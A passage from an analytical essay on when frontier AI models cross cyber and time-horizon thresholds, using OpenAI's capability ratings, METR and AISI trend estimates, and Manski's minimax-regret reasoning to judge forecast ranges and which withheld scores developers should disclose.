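Using 9 July also requires trusting that Sol was below Critical. OpenAI tested this mainly with VulnLMP, an internal evaluation in which the model spends several days searching widely used, well-defended software for flaws. Sol found promising flaws and built parts of exploits, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI attributed this mostly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue. Sol also solved none of the nine hardest challenges set by Irregular, a security company. That is weak evidence of inability, because a model with a 28% chance of solving each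 challenge would still fail all nine about one time in twenty.

When OpenAI previewed Sol in June, it said the model had produced no complete exploit "under the conditions tested". In the August update, OpenAI describes testing at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an upper bound on capabilities. This accounts for one setting that users can change, but not for better tools, which can raise a score sharply, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo.

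The date of 1 September depends on OpenAI's reading of its own threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence of skill, but the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI does not define how many. OpenAI also paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly easier to meet. Someone who reads the threshold more strictly could accept all of these results and still date the crossing later.

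The date is much clearer for released models. OpenAI rated every earlier release below Critical and began releasing Astra on 3 September, so released models first reached Critical on that date if the ratings are right. However, OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

### What the dates change

The record passes the first test for OpenAI's released models because it rules out every date but one. For all of OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, it rules out only dates after 1 September unless the reader adds an assumption about the unreleased models.

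Whether both ends of the 54-day window lead to the same action depends on who is acting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI didn't need the exact date, because these measures made sense whether Astra had crossed the threshold in July or would cross it in late August.

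An outsider checking whether OpenAI followed its own policy does need to know when Astra became Critical. If that happened on 1 September, the stricter controls came more than three weeks early. If an early version was already Critical on 10 July, OpenAI developed it for four weeks without them. This range of dates is too wide to show whether OpenAI complied, though it is precise enough to help the company decide what to do next.

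Dated VulnLMP results for successive versions of Astra could narrow the range considerably. OpenAI used VulnLMP to place Sol below Critical, but *Path to Astra* contains no VulnLMP result for Astra. Publishing these results would put both models on the same test and show when the first complete exploit appeared. OpenAI could withhold the technical details and publish only whether each version had succeeded.

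### Forecasting a month of work

A forecast has the additional problem that the later scores don't exist yet. Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The starting point is METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.38

METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its older estimate, going back to 2019, was a doubling about every seven months, or 207 days in the version used here. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. The table counts from early May 2026 and adds a slower rate for comparison.

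| Doubling time | Days to reach 167 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 301 | March 2027 |
| 110 days | 372 | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 700 | April 2028 |
| 365 days | 1,235 | September 2029 |

March 2027 cannot serve as the earliest date in a forecast of "between March 2027 and April 2028", because it assumes that Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours in May. METR had established only that it was at least 16 hours. If the true horizon was 100 hours, the month-long threshold of 167 hours was less than one doubling away. If it was 200 hours, Mythos Preview had already crossed the threshold. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also fall on both sides of 167 hours, so the identified set still includes the possibility that the threshold has already been crossed.

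Newer measurements would change the starting point. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A higher lower bound would make the latest date earlier. For example, if an evaluator had established a horizon of at least 32 hours in May, the 207-day rate would give 493 days instead of 700. A higher lower bound would not restore an earliest date, which requires an upper bound on the current horizon.

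### How slow growth could be

The latest date survives the missing upper bound. If Mythos Preview's horizon was longer than 16 hours, the crossing would come sooner than April 2028, so the date still works as a limit. But it depends on a minimum growth rate, an assumption that the horizon never takes longer than 207 days on average to double. Dividing the number of days to a deadline by 3.38 gives the slowest growth at which models would still cross in time:

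| Conclusion | Breakdown point (average doubling time) |
|---|---|
| A crossing by the end of 2026 | 70 days |
| A crossing by the end of 2027 | 178 days |
| A crossing by the end of 2028 | 286 days |
| A crossing by the end of 2029 | 394 days |

Someone who is confident that the time horizon will double at least once every nine months can conclude that models will cross the threshold by the end of 2028. They will cross it by the end of 2027 only if the doubling time is shorter than seven months, METR's older estimate.

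Developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power that they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is already large. It estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024. At that rate, going from 16 to 167 hours would take a little over two years.

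Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a different reason to doubt the fastest rate. METR assumes each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian instead estimated difficulty with a flexible curve, using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

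Models crossed much of that easy stretch fairly recently. METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Part of the fast growth since 2024 probably reflects the flat part of the curve. If so, an 89-day doubling time would be too optimistic for longer tasks. Nobody knows whether the straight part continues to 167 hours, since METR's suite has few tasks longer than 8 hours.

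The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes lowered the early points and raised the late ones, which steepened the trend without any new model. METR notes that the new doubling time is still within the old estimate's confidence interval.

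AI capabilities may grow more slowly on tasks in real companies than on any test suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer because software has to score them. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His figures don't refute METR's, which use a 50% success rate and a different kind of work. But they mean that a forecast for the 167-hour threshold on METR's tasks may be years too early for month-long projects inside a company.

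Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months from algorithms, computing power or data. But they changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion. It therefore supports a guess that growth will continue until late 2027 better than it supports a guaranteed minimum rate.

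### Whether the forecast is useful

The forecast only partly passes the first test. With a minimum growth rate, it excludes dates after April 2028, but it can't exclude any earlier date, including dates already past.

The second test depends on how long a response takes, and the forecast is much more useful to organisations that respond slowly. In late November 2026, April 2028 was a little over 16 months away. A company that needs two years to build safeguards for models that can work alone for a month should start immediately, whether the threshold has already been crossed or will be crossed in April 2028. A company that needs three months could wait for most of 2027 if it knew that April 2028 was right, but it is already late if the threshold has been crossed.

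An upper bound on the current horizon would narrow the range most. Suppose an evaluator could show in late November 2026 that no model had a horizon above 40 hours, and that horizons could realistically double no faster than once every 89 days. Models would still need at least 2.06 doublings, or 184 days, to reach the threshold, so they could cross it in late May 2027 at the earliest. This bound would require longer test tasks and a growth cap that holds, and such caps have a poor record.

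### How growth caps have fared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the length of cyber tasks these models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI then reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that some models had exceeded both trends.

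Reaching a threshold eight times the current length takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. A forecaster who had used the first rate as a cap on growth would have ruled out a crossing during the roughly ten months between those dates, even though the second rate allowed one. Models above the second trend could cross the threshold even earlier.

Using a trend as a cap would have been part of the mistake. A fitted trend is a kind of average, so some models should land above it even if nothing has changed. A cap has to exceed the fastest growth that could occur, which may be faster than any growth in the past data. A forecaster can add a margin, for example by allowing growth at twice the measured rate, but could not have told from AISI's first estimate how large the margin needed to be.

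Scores on individual tests can also jump from one model to the next. AISI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Sol in 7. On a similar network with better defences, neither model completed the attack, although Sol reached step 21 of 23 more often. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the completion rate rose by 50 percentage points on one test and not at all on the other, which shows how hard it is to choose a single cap even for two closely related tests.

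The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found on Anthropic's internal index was also larger than expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Given those expectations, a cap 30% above the earlier rate would have seemed generous, but it would have been too low.

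Infobae reports that METR suggests the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second possibility would not make the cap more reliable, since a forecaster in 2025 would have based the cap on that same slow period. Published scores might not have given much warning either. thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

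A growth cap cannot help forecast when a model will reach a threshold that has no score attached. OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical about seven months later. No published scale measures the distance between the two levels, so even someone who knew exactly how fast cyber capability was growing could not have calculated in February how long it would take to get from High to Critical.

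### Acting on a range of probabilities

People often have to decide whether to prepare for a threshold crossing before anyone can say when it will happen. For such decisions, Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been.

Suppose protection costs c and prevents the entire loss L that a crossing would otherwise cause. The probability p of a crossing lies between a and b. Without protection, the expected loss is pL.

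- Someone who buys protection regrets it most if the probability was as low as possible. The largest regret is c − aL.
- Someone who waits regrets it most if the probability was as high as possible. The largest regret is bL − c.

Protection has the smaller maximum regret when c − aL is less than bL − c. Rearranging gives the rule:

protect if c / L < (a + b) / 2

The rule is needed only when c/L lies between a and b. If c/L is below a, protecting has the lower expected loss whatever the true probability is, and if c/L is above b, waiting always does.

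In an invented example, a hospital group can spend £2 million to protect its computers against AI-driven attacks. It expects to lose £10 million if models cross a certain cyber threshold before it buys protection. It believes the probability of a crossing in the next year is between 0.05 and 0.60, so its expected loss without protection is between £0.5 million and £6 million. Its largest regret is £1.5 million if it buys protection and £4 million if it waits, so it should buy. The formula gives the same result, because c/L is 0.2, which is below the range's midpoint of 0.325.

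If an evaluator's report lowers the upper probability to 0.30, the largest regret from waiting falls to £1 million. The largest regret from protection is still £1.5 million, so the hospitals should wait. Maximin is a more cautious rule that compares only the worst expected loss from each action. The hospitals would still buy protection under it, because waiting has a worst expected loss of £3 million and protection costs £2 million.

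Manski also considers decisions that people can divide. If the hospitals can protect some of their sites, and both costs and losses are proportional to the number of sites, the share to protect under the original range is:

(bL − c) / ((b − a)L) = (6 − 2) / (6 − 0.5) = 0.73

Protecting 73% of the sites reduces the largest regret to about £1.1 million, lower than if all or none were protected. Partial protection works for hospitals with separate systems, but it works less well for a developer deciding whether to secure a single model, because someone who steals or misuses the model needs only one unprotected route to it.

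A set of possible crossing dates is not enough to produce the hospitals' range of 0.05 to 0.60. If every date in the set falls within the next year, the probability of a crossing in that year is 1, and if none does, it is 0. If only some do, the dates alone allow any probability from 0 to 1. A narrower range requires a further assumption, such as a judgement about how likely growth is to slow.

If the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5, so the rule is to buy protection whenever it costs less than half the possible loss. The rule gives the same answer for any threat about which the decision-maker knows nothing, so it could justify expensive protection against events that almost nobody considers plausible. It can't distinguish serious threats from remote ones without some evidence or judgement about their probability.

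### Which missing score to ask for

The best score for an outsider to request, if they could persuade a developer to disclose one more, depends on what they want to know. In the eight-model example, the scores from quarters 1, 4 and 6 are missing and the threshold is 0.60. The table shows how much disclosing each one would narrow the slope's worst-case range and which crossing dates would remain possible.

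| Disclosed score | Reduction in the slope's range | Crossing dates if the score is below 0.60 | Crossing dates if it is 0.60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 0.060 | 4, 6 or 7 | 1 |
| Quarter 4 | 0.012 | 1, 6 or 7 | 1 or 4 |
| Quarter 6 | 0.060 | 1, 4 or 7 | 1, 4 or 6 |

The scores from quarters 1 and 6 are equally useful for bounding the slope, but the quarter 1 score is much more useful for bounding the crossing date. A high quarter 1 score would settle the date, and a low one would halve the gap between the earliest and latest possible dates, from six quarters to three. Whatever the quarter 6 score was, the crossing could still have happened in quarter 1, and that gap would be at least five quarters.

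Assuming that scores never fall from one model to the next reverses this ranking. Under that assumption, the crossing came in quarter 6 or 7, and only the quarter 6 score can determine which. The quarter 1 score, previously the most useful, would no longer affect the date.

If the threshold were 0.40 instead of 0.60, and scores never fell, the crossing would have come in quarter 4 or 5. The quarter 4 score would show which, although it is the least useful of the three for estimating the slope. A developer asked only for "more transparency" may therefore disclose a score that improves the trend estimate but leaves the crossing date as uncertain as before.

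A disclosure has practical value to a decision-maker only if some possible result would change the decision. The hospitals would have bought protection when the probability range was 0.05 to 0.60. A report that raised the lower probability to 0.20 would narrow that range by more than a quarter, but the hospitals would still buy protection. A report that lowered the upper probability to 0.30 would lead them to wait and could save them £2 million.

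### The dispute over wide bounds

William Cochran objected that worst-case values for surveys are too large to be useful. His objection applies even more strongly to the frontier score, because a single withheld score raises the upper bound to 100%. A report of "anywhere up to 100%" is never wrong, but it does not let a regulator distinguish a developer that withheld one score from one that withheld fifty.

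Bayesian statisticians would instead assign probabilities to the possible reasons for withholding a score and to the values that each reason makes likely, then choose the action with the best expected result. This approach uses knowledge that worst-case bounds leave out. Hardly anyone believes that the quarter 1 model had a perfect score when its neighbours scored 0.10 and 0.22, yet that possibility counts as much towards the worst-case range as any other. Long applies this approach to leaderboards, treating an evaluation as a choice among actions where some mistakes are worse than others. Probabilities also let analysts calculate how much a disclosure would help on average, not only whether it could matter.

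Published scores may never correct a mistaken belief about selection. In the small selection model for the eight-model example, κ was the relative chance that a developer publishes a score of at least 0.60. Suppose two analysts hold different beliefs about κ, both of which fit the published scores perfectly. One believes that κ is 0.5 and estimates that 33% of the models reach the threshold. The other believes that κ is 1.5, because high scores attract customers, and estimates 14%.

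Suppose each analyst must decide whether to buy protection against a model chosen at random from the eight, and protection costs 20% of the possible loss. The first analyst would buy it and the second would not. More published scores of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. An analyst with no view about κ who used minimax regret would buy protection, because the worst-case range of 0.125 to 0.50 has a midpoint of 0.31, which is above 0.20.

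Manski does not object to Bayesian decisions when the person making them finds the probabilities credible. He objects to researchers adopting an assumption because it produces a single answer, a temptation he calls "the lure of incredible certitude". He argues that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should report that range. Weak assumptions also lead to some conclusions that people with different beliefs can all accept. The two analysts disagree about κ, but both must agree that at least one and at most four models in eight reach the threshold.

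Manski also warns against replacing a hard question with an easier one. He quotes John Tukey, who had worked with Cochran on the original proposal: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question". Statisticians can estimate the average of the published scores precisely, but that average is of little use to a regulator who wants to know when a developer crossed a threshold.

One of Manski's examples, climate modeling, resembles the problem of rival capability trends. Dozens of research groups run their own climate models, and researchers have not been able to tell from past data which is best. They usually combine the models into a single projection. Manski and two colleagues instead kept several credible models and used minimax regret to look for a policy whose cost would be close to the best achievable under any of them. A forecaster could treat the 89-day and 207-day doubling times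 in the same way. Averaging the two forecasts gives about 500 days, which neither trend predicts. It is more practical to keep both and ask which preparations would be reasonable under either.

Manski's reply answers Cochran's objection when further credible assumptions are available. In the eight-model example, ruling out falls of 0.15 or more reduced the possible crossing dates from four to two. When no such assumption is available, as with the upper bound on METR's time horizons, the objection still stands, and a decision has to be based on judgement about probabilities or on the consequences alone.

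Minimax regret also has a limitation that matters when developers are secretive. Manski notes that decision theory starts from a list of everything that might be true and does not account for possibilities missing from the list. An analyst who considers only announced models may calculate the regrets correctly and still choose badly, because the first model to cross the threshold may be one outsiders have never heard of.
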